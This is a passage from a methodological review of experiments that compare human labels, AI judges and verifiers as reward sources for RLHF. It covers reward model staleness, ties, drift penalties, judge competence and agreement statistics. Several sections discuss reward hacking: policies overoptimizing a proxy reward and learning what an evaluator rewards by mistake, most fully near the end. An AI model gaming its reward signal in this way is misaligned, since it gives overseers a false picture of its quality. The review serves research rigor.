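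Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why more labels do not fix this staleness. A reward model of limited size cannot match human preferences on every answer, so training it on labels for the SFT model's answers makes it accurate mainly on those. The best fit for those answers is generally not the best fit for the answers the policy writes later, even with unlimited labels. The argument does not apply to a reward model flexible enough to represent the preferences exactly, but it is unsafe to assume that a reward model is that flexible.

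They tested this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, to make labeling and evaluation cheap. A 1-billion-parameter policy learned to summarize Reddit posts. With the usual frozen reward model, it beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, averaged over three seeds. They then retrained the reward model twice during training on the same labeled pairs, giving more weight to pairs the current policy was likely to write. The win rate rose to 73.6%, with no new labels or samples.

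Part of that gain comes from a looser drift penalty, because the method also measured drift from the latest policy instead of from the SFT model. In a single-seed breakdown, ordinary training scored 59.6%, ordinary training with the changed penalty scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 68.6% with one reward model retraining and 71.7% with two. Changing only the penalty produced about two thirds of the full improvement, so the study is good evidence about drift as well as about reward model staleness.

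The same effect appears with an AI labeler. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and also judged the result, the frozen reward model gave a win rate of 57.0% and the full method 70.4%. The route to the policy therefore causes the staleness, whoever the labeler is. If a study sends human labels through a frozen reward model but has an AI judge score every new answer, it wrongly attributes the effect of the route to the human raters. Lee and colleagues got better results when their judge scored answers directly than when they trained a reward model on its labels. Yu ran the cleanest test of the route alone, giving both methods the same comparisons in six environments with ten seeds per claim. Fitting a reward model was never better than using the comparisons directly, and was worse where a sum of per-step rewards explained the comparisons poorly.

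Developers could update the human arm by collecting labels on the current policy's answers, which would take money and time. The delay confounds the matched-label question but not the as-available one.

### Grades, ties and soft labels

Rewards also differ in how finely they separate answers. Because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers, every tie weakens its signal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured this in September 2026 with two quantities. For groups $g$ in a set $G$, with $m_g$ answers earning rewards $r_{g,1},\dots,r_{g,m_g}$, the tie rate is

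$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\frac{1}{\binom{m_g}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\mathbb{I}\,[r_{g,a}=r_{g,b}]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward. If six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, a tie rate of 53.6%, but the group is not uniform and still produces an update.

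A pass-or-fail verifier cannot avoid a high tie rate. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, two independent answers tie with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is at least 50% and is 82% when one answer in ten is correct.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In one condition the judge marked each criterion true or false, and in the other it graded each one from 0 to 10. A stronger model that was not used in training scored the trained policies.

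Grading lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. The trained policy scored higher with grades in 10 of 16 comparisons: 7 of 8 with the 20-billion-parameter judge and 3 of 8 with the 3-billion-parameter one. Many of the differences are no larger than the spread between repeated runs. The clearest difference was on scholarly questions, where one policy's score rose from 0.557 to 0.589.

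The larger judge's grades were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, measured by agreement with a panel of stronger models, but training on the grades still produced better policies. The two accuracy figures are not quite comparable, since a grade that is off by one point loses only a tenth of a mark and a wrong verdict loses the whole mark. Even so, matching a study's arms on label accuracy does not ensure that their rewards are equally useful.

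Tie rates are worth reporting as a diagnostic, but they cannot replace the policy's score, because more ties do not always come with a lower score. Asking the smaller judge to check all criteria in one call raised the share of uniform groups on science questions from 2.6% to 33.8% for one policy, and its score on held-out science questions fell from 0.516 to 0.494. But when the larger judge gave verdicts without a written explanation, the share of uniform groups on medical questions rose from 6.2% to 38.8%, and the scores did not fall (0.323 against 0.321 on one test, 0.262 against 0.261 on the other). The ties were counted over the first 80 training steps of one seed, which may partly explain why the scores did not fall as ties rose.

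A tie can also be the right result. If a group contains eight correct answers, a verifier gives them all 1 and the policy does not change. A judge might give seven of them 0.80 and one 0.81. Standard GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so the favored answer gets a push of 2.65 units, the same as a single right answer among seven wrong ones. If the extra 0.01 reflects only the judge's taste in phrasing, the finer reward has added noise that affects training as strongly as a real difference in correctness would.

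Comparisons and scores can favor different policies even when both are free of error. In Yu's example, one option always earns 0, and another earns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The second option wins 90% of comparisons but has an average reward of −1.1, so training on comparisons moves the policy toward it, while training on average reward moves the policy away. GRPO with its usual normalization also picked the second option in all 20 runs.

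Soft labels, such as the 0.6-to-0.4 splits from Lee and colleagues' judge, raise a similar issue for preference pairs. Estimating a 60% preference to within 5 points takes about 96 hard labels, which only name a winner, so one accurate soft label can replace many hard ones. If the soft label is biased, the reward model learns the bias just as precisely. Soft labels also stop the reward model from becoming overconfident. A 0.6 label is best fitted by a reward difference of 0.41, while the loss on a single hard label keeps falling as the difference grows in the winner's favor.

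To give both arms the same label format, researchers can round the judge's probabilities to a winner, which discards information about how confident the judge was. They can also collect several human votes per pair, so that three votes out of five become a label of 0.6, but this makes the human arm more expensive. Reporting the judge arm's results with both probabilities and rounded labels shows how much of its lead comes from the format.

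### How far each arm moves from the starting model

Reward hacking makes the result depend on how hard the training pushes. The standard account dates from 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the gold-model set-up. They trained small reward models on a large one's labels, optimized against the small ones and tracked the large one's score. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the drift from the starting policy, the true reward in reinforcement learning followed

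$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta'\log d)$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ that depend on the reward model. The true reward rises, peaks and falls, while the proxy keeps rising. Take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta'=0.4$. One policy stops at a drift of 4 and has a true reward of 1.45. Another stops at 20 and has 1.79, and a third goes on to 64 and falls back to 1.35. All three used the same reward model. If they had been the human, judge and verifier arms of a study, the ranking would have come entirely from where each run stopped.

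Arms trained for the same number of steps can easily stop at different distances from the starting policy. A group with uniform rewards produces no update, so a verifier arm with many such groups moves less. Using the same penalty weight does not equalize the arms either, because label noise shrinks the reward. If a careful rater prefers one answer 90% of the time, the fitted reward difference is 2.20. Randomly flipping 25% of the labels lowers the 90% to 70% and the difference to 0.85. With a penalty weight of 1, the policy then multiplies the odds of the better answer by 2.3 instead of 9. The policy trained on the noisier source therefore moves less, and it may look worse because it has learned less or better because it has had less chance to hack the reward.

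*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) offers some indirect support. Reward models trained on UltraFeedback kept their performance when labels were randomly flipped, up to a certain rate. With 30% of labels flipped, their calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Flipping labels would have this effect if it made overconfident scores less extreme. A study that checked only which answer the reward model ranks first would show hardly any change.

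Gao, Schulman and Hilton also varied the number of labels but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted drift, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

They proved upper and lower bounds of this form in a simplified model, where true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution and the labels may be noisy. They then used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. They optimized by picking the best of several sampled answers or by reweighting the answers, without updating a policy step by step, so the formula still needs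 testing in full reinforcement learning.

According to the formula, extra labels add little to the gain once there are many. With the earlier example's 2,500 and 16,000 clean-label equivalents, the judge arm has 6.4 times the information but a gain only about 11% larger. (The full bound also contains the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. If that share is one in a hundred, the advantage is 26%.) When the permitted drift is small, the gain in the formula doesn't depend on the number of labels. An experiment with a strong penalty on drift may find two sources equally good because neither policy was allowed to move far enough for the better labels to matter.

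### Settings tuned for one arm

Liu and colleagues note that tuning the drift penalty can substantially change the final model. Researchers usually apply a recipe that works for one reward source to the other, or tune their new method and run the older one on its defaults. If repeated runs of the same arm have a standard deviation of 2 points and the settings make no difference, picking the best of eight runs still raises that arm's score by 2.8 points on average, which is larger than many reported gaps. To avoid this bias, researchers can give each arm the same number of trials, choose settings on validation prompts, and rerun the chosen settings with fresh seeds.

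Tuning only one arm is less of a worry when that arm still loses. Ackermann and colleagues tried several penalty weights for the standard method and left their own method's weight at the default of 0.05. Tuning improved the standard method but didn't close the gap. They also reported two rival methods at 100,000 training samples because longer training made those methods worse, a choice that favors the rivals.

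### Remedies

Learning curves distinguish random label noise from systematic bias better than a comparison at a single label count. Researchers train each arm on, say, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 labels, with each smaller set contained in the next, and plot the policy's score against the count. If the sources differ only in random noise, the curves have the same shape, but the noisier source needs more labels to reach the same score, 1.56 times as many with the error rates used earlier. If the judge has a systematic bias, its curve levels off at a lower score, and no number of its labels will match the human arm. Five sizes, two sources and three seeds require 30 training runs.

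The curves can also cross because of the algorithm. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with different dataset sizes, DPO and a variant of it did better than reinforcement learning with few labels and worse with many. Researchers who test only one small number of labels could mistake an algorithm's advantage for a label source's advantage.

An extra arm can separate the effect of the route from the effect of the label source. In a study that compares human labels with a verifier, the researchers can have the verifier label the same old pairs that the human raters saw, fit a reward model to those labels, freeze it, and train a policy on it exactly as in the human arm. If the human arm solves 60% of the test problems, this distilled-verifier arm 63% and the ordinary verifier arm 70%, then 3 of the 10 points come from the source and 7 from the route. The verifier can label only pairs with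 one right and one wrong answer, so the human arm should train on only those pairs too. A study with an AI judge that scores new answers directly needs the same extra arm, but the judge can label every pair.

Experimenters can control for optimization pressure by saving checkpoints throughout training, measuring each one's drift on a common set of prompts, and plotting true quality against drift for every arm. Comparing the arms at the same drift shows which reward improves the policy more for a given departure from the starting model. But by Aouad and colleagues' law, the permitted drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, so a single limit low enough for the arm with few labels holds back the arm with many. Comparing each arm at its own best drift avoids this problem but again raises the question of who chose the checkpoint, and on what evidence.

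## When the AI judge is stronger than the people it replaces

Two arms of an experiment can have the same prompts, answers, label counts and drift but still differ in the quality of their labelers. Experiments on AI feedback often compare crowd workers, who have little training in the task and little incentive to spend time on it, with one of the strongest language models available. If the policy trained on the model's labels performs better, the experiment may show only that more competent labelers produce better policies.

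Suppose crowd workers pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, a frontier model and a panel of specialists each pick it 85% of the time, and all their errors are random. Under the flip rule, each of the model's labels on a close pair carries about three times as much information as a crowd label (0.7² against 0.4²). Researchers who compare the model with the crowd will probably report that AI feedback wins, while those who compare it with the specialists will report a tie.

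### What "human" and "AI" bundle together

The two words cover at least four properties that researchers can vary separately: competence, time and tools, access to an answer key, and consistency. Competence is the ability to tell which answer is better from the prompt and the answers alone.

Time and tools determine how much of that ability a labeler can use. A specialist with one minute per pair and no search engine may miss an invented citation that the same person would catch in ten minutes. AI judges can be limited in similar ways, for example by not being allowed to reason at length before answering. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, equalized these conditions by giving language models and human coders the same written instructions and barring the coders from consulting each other or any outside source. That makes the comparison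 fair, but it also removes help that a working rater might have.

Access to an answer key can matter more than ability. A judge that sees the stored answer to an algebra problem only has to compare two expressions, while a rater without it has to solve the problem. If only the judge gets the key, the experiment largely measures the effect of having the key. Extra information doesn't always help, though. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges on whether two database entries refer to the same thing. When the prompt exposed a label, the judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.78 to 0.87 on non-matching pairs but at only 0.23 to 0.41 on matching ones.

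A consistent labeler gives the same verdict when something irrelevant changes. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common view that human feedback is noisy but unbiased, while AI feedback is biased but not noisy. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found AI judges less consistent than that. When three open-weight judges compared pairs of answers in both orders, swapping the order reversed their verdicts on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of items. When Jha changed only the output format, one judge agreed with its own earlier labels on 47.2% of 500 items, with 146 verdicts moving from answer A to answer B and 3 from B to A. Collecting more labels with the same prompt would not remove this kind of error. Larger commercial judges may be more consistent, but a study has to measure this for the judge it uses.

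### Crowd workers, experts and judges on the same items

Jha's main data came from MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each labeled by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so an "expert majority" often depends on how researchers break ties. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. Even on these items, the experts and the crowd chose different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

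All three judges agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts. On items where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, the widest gap was 53.8% agreement with the crowd against 46.9% with the experts, and the narrowest was 46.9% against 43.2%. Over all items, the gaps shrink to between 2 and 4 points, and for two of the judges the confidence interval touches zero. Jha suggests, but did not test, that developers may have trained these judges on the preferences of paid crowd workers. If so, comparing such a judge with crowd labels will make human and AI labels look more alike than comparing it with expert labels would.

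Nakamura and colleagues found the opposite ranking on a different task. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political-science studies and asked 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers to classify them. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the seven studies where the students agreed with each other most, their average α was 0.61, and the α between the students and each model except the oldest was 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the students' α was 0.28, and the same models' α with them was 0.29 to 0.44. The crowd workers agreed with the students much less than the models did.

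These models would therefore look better than "humans" in a study that hired a crowd and about as good as them in a study that hired attentive students. The students were the paper's authors and had no training on the individual tasks, so a trained team might do better. The task also had written rules, which most preference labeling lacks, and this may explain why the judges agreed more with careful readers here and with the crowd in Jha's data.

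The instructions also matter. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one of the 14 studies, the students' α rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two weaker models did worse under the longer rules. If researchers refine a judge's prompt over many rounds but give the raters a first draft of the guidelines, part of the judge's apparent competence comes from the extra refinement.

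### What agreement with humans can show

Researchers usually validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. This agreement rate cannot establish how good the judge is when the people make mistakes. Suppose each rater is right on 80% of pairs. The table shows three hypothetical judges that agree with a rater equally often.

| Judge's accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement with a rater |
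|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 2% | 74% |
| 80% | 67% | 7% | 74% |
| 70% | 62% | 12% | 74% |

The judges differ in how many of the rater's mistakes they share. Two raters with independent errors would agree on only 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), so all three judges agree with a rater more often than a second rater would, even the judge that is less accurate than the raters. In a typical check of this kind, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behavior, reports that its judge matched six annotators on 86.7% of verdicts, about as closely as the annotators matched each other. That is reassuring if the annotators were careful, but it does not show that the judge or the annotators were right.

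Raw agreement also depends on how often labelers would agree by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if both labelers kept their overall habits but chose at random. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts on 75.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9%, which looks like a tie, but their κ values were 0.44 and 0.27. Working backwards, chance agreement was about 56% for the first and 64% for the second.

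Comparing an AI judge with the average of several experts can also make the judge look better than the experts. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts rated replies on three qualities, and their agreement ranged from a κ of 0.80 on one quality to 0.40 on another. Two AI judges reached 0.63 to 0.72 against the experts' average, so they seem to beat the experts on the quality the experts agreed on least. The paper warns against this reading because averaging cancels part of each expert's error. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.40 because each adds independent error to a shared quality, a judge that measured the quality perfectly would correlate at $\sqrt{0.40}=0.63$ with one expert and $\sqrt{0.57}=0.76$ with the average of both. Such data could not distinguish a judge that scores 0.76 from a perfect one.

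The remedy is to compare the judge with annotators who agree closely with one another. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two locally run judges against nine annotators whose ratings correlated at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among the annotators is unlikely to explain a large gap between them and a judge. Such panels are rare for open-ended conversation. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and a judge's agreement with the most common label depended heavily on how many raters had chosen it. Even on the unanimous items, the judge's agreement with the raters was 0.63 on a graded scale and 0.93 on a yes-or-no question.

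### GPT-4 as teacher and as judge

The choice of model for the SFT answers can also give one arm access to a stronger model. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) found this flaw in open-source work of the time. Developers commonly fine-tuned a base model on answers from GPT-3.5, trained it further on preferences from GPT-4, and credited AI feedback for the improvement. But GPT-4 had contributed only to the feedback stage, so nobody could tell whether the gain came from learning by preference or from access to a better model.

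The researchers took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations shared by users. GPT-3.5 had written the original answers, and the researchers had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts. They used base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. In the feedback pipeline, they first trained a base model with SFT on 10% of the prompts. For each of the other 90%, they paired an answer from the teacher, the model that wrote the SFT answers, with one from the fine-tuned model, had a judge pick the better one, and trained with DPO. The competing arms used SFT on all the prompts and no feedback. The split left most of the data for feedback without weakening the starting model much, because SFT on all the prompts was barely better than SFT on 10% of them in a test on Llama 7B.

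Each policy's score was its win rate against an older GPT-3 model on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. When GPT-3.5 wrote the SFT answers, GPT-4's feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 points for every base model except Llama 7B. SFT on GPT-4's own answers, without feedback, matched or beat that pipeline for every base model. The pattern was the same with Claude in both roles. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing.

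Llama 7B's small gain could have come from the model itself or from the weak answers it contributed to its preference pairs. To find out which, the researchers swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the resulting win rates, which have standard errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

| Policy being trained | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
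| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Changing the data moved either policy's score by 2.6 points, about as much as chance would, while changing the policy moved the score by 23.5. The swap shows how badly a comparison can go wrong if its two arms start from different base models, but it shows nothing about labelers because GPT-4 labeled all the pairs.

The paper also gives an artificial example with 100 possible actions ranked by their true reward. A strong teacher's actions center on the 80th percentile and a weak student's on the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. The other fits a reward to 500,000 pairs of the student's actions with error-free preference labels, then favors the actions that score highly. The imitating policy gets a higher average reward because the student's pairs contain almost no good actions to reinforce. The example only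 loosely matches the language-model experiment, in which one answer in every pair came from the teacher.

The model that gave the feedback also judged the final policies, using the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues argue that this should have helped the feedback arm, which makes the success of SFT more striking. But GPT-4 may also favor a policy that imitates it because the answers sound like its own, so a different judge might have found a larger or smaller gap. The study compares two uses of a strong model and has no human arm, so it provides no evidence on whether AI labels beat human ones. The researchers warn against extending the result to human feedback, since people may be better at judging long, careful answers than at writing them. They attribute the gains from feedback "virtually entirely" to the weak teacher in the abstract, but write in the conclusion only that the gains might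 be an artifact of it.

### Whether the result has held up

Later experiments support the warning about mismatched teachers but not a general rule that SFT is enough. The cleanest check gives both methods the same teacher's answers, as *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) did on maths problems. It compared SFT on a teacher's correct answers with DPO on the same answers paired with incorrect ones. DPO matched or beat SFT for most of the small models, but it barely changed Gemma-2-2B's accuracy and lost to SFT for another model with one of two teachers. DPO failed where the student, before training, gave the teacher's answers a low probability, and a round of SFT beforehand helped those students.

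SFT on answers weaker than the policy's own makes the policy worse. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an average benchmark score of 63.9. SFT on the preferred answers in pairs generated by weaker models lowered the score to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. In a larger comparison, preference training on a 3-billion-parameter model's answers improved a policy more than SFT on a 72-billion-parameter model's answers. The paper acknowledges that this policy had already been through SFT on strong answers, so it may have had little left to gain from more. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also found SFT on UltraFeedback's preferred answers ineffective. SFT left Mistral-7B with raw and length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates below 2%, compared with 9.4% and 16.8% after DPO.

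These results do not contradict those of Sharma and colleagues, who used excellent answers for SFT, while these studies mostly used mediocre ones. When the SFT answers are good, preference training can add too little to measure. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) added preference pairs to SFT data, both carefully curated. Human assessors favored the combined model, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.166).

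*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also suggests that a stronger labeler doesn't always train a better policy. Its main recipe used no judge and labeled the larger model's answer as the better one. When GPT-4o relabeled the same pairs, it agreed with this rule 80.5% of the time, and the policy trained on its labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the policy trained on the rule's labels. The rule works because the answers in each pair came from models of known sizes. It can't rank two answers from the same model, so the labeler's competence should matter more for those pairs.

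### Human input inside the AI arm

An arm that uses AI labels may still depend on people. Developers usually trained the judge on human preferences before the study began. People also write the principles it applies, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes as a human-written "constitution". In medicine or law, specialists may write the grading criteria, and *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) found that expert-written rubrics made training considerably more effective.

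Human labels also guide the choice of judge and prompt. Nakamura and colleagues recommend testing several models on a small human-labeled sample and dropping any that agree with people much less than people agree with each other. This is sound practice for annotation, but in a comparison of reward sources, the AI arm has then used human labels that the label count omits, and the judge agrees with people partly because it was selected for that agreement.

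Some judges receive the human labels directly. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) showed judges the ratings that crowd workers had given to answers to the same prompt. The judges then agreed more with each other and with the researchers' own labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026) studied advertising in chatbot replies and found that an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences predicted people's choices better than a majority vote of eight untrained judges. The eight often agreed with each other, so pooling their votes added little independent information.

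*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) shows how this can mislead. Tao and Li trained a tiny model, with 125 million parameters, on part of Anthropic's public set of about 100,000 crowd-labeled conversations on helpfulness and harmlessness, then used it to label the rest. A large reward model scored policies trained on these labels as high as or higher than policies trained on the original human labels for the same pairs. GPT-4, a second evaluator, rated the two about equal on 100 prompts.

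Tao and Li then varied the labeler from 125 million parameters to 1.3 billion, to 8 billion and finally to GPT-4. The three smaller labelers produced nearly equal policies, and the smallest sometimes beat GPT-4. From this, Tao and Li concluded that the labeler's size hardly matters. But the three smaller labelers had trained on human labels from the same dataset, whereas GPT-4 had only a prompt. The small models may have worked by smoothing out individual crowd workers' mistakes while keeping the crowd's general preferences. So although the experiment is good evidence that a small model can extend a set of human labels, it is weak evidence that AI feedback can replace them.

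### Separating strength from source

Comparing judges of increasing ability can show how much of an AI arm's advantage comes from the judge's strength. Researchers have each judge label the same pairs, train one policy on each set of labels, and compare those policies with the human arm. If the weak judges' policies do worse than the human arm and the strong judges' policies do better, the result depends on competence. The judges should differ only in ability, so either all should be prompted or all should be trained on human labels. Model size is a rough guide to ability, and accuracy on a trusted set of labels is a better one. On the entity-matching task, agreement with the human consensus (κ) was 0.743 for GPT-4o mini, 0.812 for GPT-4o and 0.871 for Claude Opus 4.7, while two annotators agreed with each other at 0.902.

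A useful comparison uses a judge no stronger than the policy, which Lee and colleagues also tried. *Grad2Reward* (2026) used a frozen copy of the starting policy, so any improvement could not come from a better model's knowledge. Such a judge works only where recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one, as *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) points out. Testing whether the judge is better than the human raters still requires a human arm.

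The human labelers should also vary in skill, with at least a crowd arm and an expert arm labeling the same pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that policies trained on crowd, expert and AI labels win 58%, 64% and 65% of comparisons against the starting model. The AI arm leads the crowd arm by 7 points but the expert arm by only 1. Expert labels are expensive, and experts disagree often enough that each pair needs more than one. Researchers can save money by training all three arms on a smaller common set. They should keep each rater's individual labels, because averaging removes the disagreement that Jha measured.

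To control for answer keys, researchers should ideally run each labeler with and without the key. If that is too expensive, they can withhold the key from everyone and use it afterwards to measure each labeler's accuracy. Human raters should have the same reference material as the judge and enough time to use it, and the study should report the median time per pair. Raters may also paste questions into a chatbot, which puts AI labels in the human arm. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for their crowd workers for this reason.

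### When the judge's strength is part of the question

The usual comparison is sound when it is meant to answer the as-available question, which requires no correction for the judge's competence. Liu and colleagues describe AI feedback in similar terms, as a cheaper substitute for human comparisons that can match them on some tasks. But outperforming a hired crowd does not show that an AI judge is better than human judgment in general.

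Comparisons meant to guide practice should also include an arm that many leave out, in which the strong model writes example answers for SFT instead of judging pairs. Sharma and colleagues note that judging may cost more than writing answers, because the judge has to read two answers where a teacher writes one. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore compare human labels, the model's labels and the model's own answers. SFT on the model's answers will probably work best for a policy that has seen few good examples, while preference labels are more promising once the policy writes about as well as the teacher.

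## When the evaluator resembles the training signal

Human raters, AI judges and verifiers can evaluate the trained policies as well as supply the training rewards. Some studies use the same source for both, as Sharma and colleagues did when they used GPT-4 to give the feedback and then judge the results. A policy trained on one source learns what that source rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. An evaluator with the same preferences and errors will score that policy higher than other evaluators would. New test prompts don't solve this, because the evaluator makes the same mistakes on them.

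Scoring every policy with every evaluator shows the problem. Each cell in the invented grid below gives the percentage of test prompts on which the evaluator prefers the policy's answer to the starting model's. Ties count as half, so 50 means no change.

| Policy trained on | Human raters | AI judge | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 64 | 59 | 52 |
| AI judge | 60 | 70 | 53 |
| Verifier | 55 | 54 | 63 |

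In each column, the policy trained on that evaluator's rewards scores highest, so in a study with only one evaluator, the choice of evaluator would have determined the winner. The off-diagonal cells show how much of a gain remains under a different evaluator. The judge-trained policy gains 20 points when scored by the judge and 10 when scored by human raters. If human raters had scored it at 50, the gain would have appeared only in the judge's scores.

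Write $Y_{sj}$ for the score that evaluator $j$ gives the policy trained on source $s$, with $H$ for human and $A$ for the AI judge. Human raters put the human arm 4 points ahead, and the judge puts its own arm 11 points ahead. The sum measures how strongly evaluators and policies of the same kind favor each other:

$$(Y_{HH}-Y_{AH})+(Y_{AA}-Y_{HA})=4+11=15$$

If each evaluator gives its own policy a 7.5-point bonus, the judge arm is really 3.5 points better. If the human raters are impartial and the judge's bias accounts for all 15 points, the human arm is 4 points better. Both accounts fit the four cells exactly, so choosing between them requires an evaluator with no tie to either arm. The verifier has no such tie and scores the two arms one point apart, but it checks only correctness.

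A lead on the diagonal can also be real. The verifier arm's 63 may reflect correct answers that raters without an answer key failed to recognize.

### The same policies under rules and under a judge

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) published something close to such a grid in *QUBRIC*, a paper about rewriting vague prompts so that a judge can grade the answers against a rubric. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with several reward signals and tested the results on benchmarks that included IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer follows formatting instructions, and Arena-Hard, where a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's.

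| Training signal | IFEval (rules) | Arena-Hard, hard prompts (judge) | Arena-Hard, creative writing (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 84.0 | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Programmatic checks | 89.4 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| Judge with rubrics, original prompts | 80.4 | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Judge with rubrics, rewritten prompts | 82.3 | 76.5 | 58.9 |

On the original prompts, the policy trained with programmatic checks scored 9.0 points higher than the judge-trained policy on IFEval, but 4.8 and 8.7 points lower on Arena-Hard. Each reward did better on the benchmark whose scoring resembles it. However, the judge-trained policy did no better on Arena-Hard than the SFT model it started from, so it led there because training with programmatic checks lowered the other policy's score. Without the SFT model for comparison, a study would have reported this lead as a gain from AI feedback.

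The prompts also differ between these arms, since those for programmatic checking had checkable constraints added. MultiChallenge, a benchmark of conversational quality, is an exception to the pattern. Programmatic checks raised its score from 40.2 to 45.4, slightly above either rubric arm (44.5).

### A second judge on new answers

The easiest test for this flaw is to score the policy again with a judge that was not used in training. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) did this for a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on rubric scores from Gemini 3 Flash. They scored ten checkpoints on 81 validation prompts and reported the best one. With Gemini as evaluator, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039 (p = 0.032). When GPT-5.4-mini graded the starting model and the chosen checkpoint, the gain was 0.023 (p = 0.243). The number of perfect answers rose from 21 to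 30 under Gemini and from 25 to 26 under GPT-5.4-mini.

The missing 0.016 does not isolate the part of the gain specific to Gemini's grading, because Rao and Callison-Burch also generated new answers for the second judge. They had picked the checkpoint by its score on the same 81 prompts, so new answers would probably lower its score even under the original judge. They acknowledge both problems and call the check inconclusive.

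The comparison also used too few prompts. The reported effect sizes imply that the gain varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.15 under one judge and 0.18 under the other. If the two measurements vary independently, detecting a difference of 0.016 between them would take roughly 1,650 prompts. Having both judges grade the same answers is a better design, because random variation in the sampled answers then affects both scores alike.

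### Training against a weak and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked the gap between the training judge and the outside evaluator throughout training. They used GRPO to train the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that a language model marked as met. The paper calls the grading model a verifier, but it is an AI judge because it is a language model applying a rubric.

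Within each subject, two runs differed only in that judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92.1% in both subjects. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from different developers and were not used in training.

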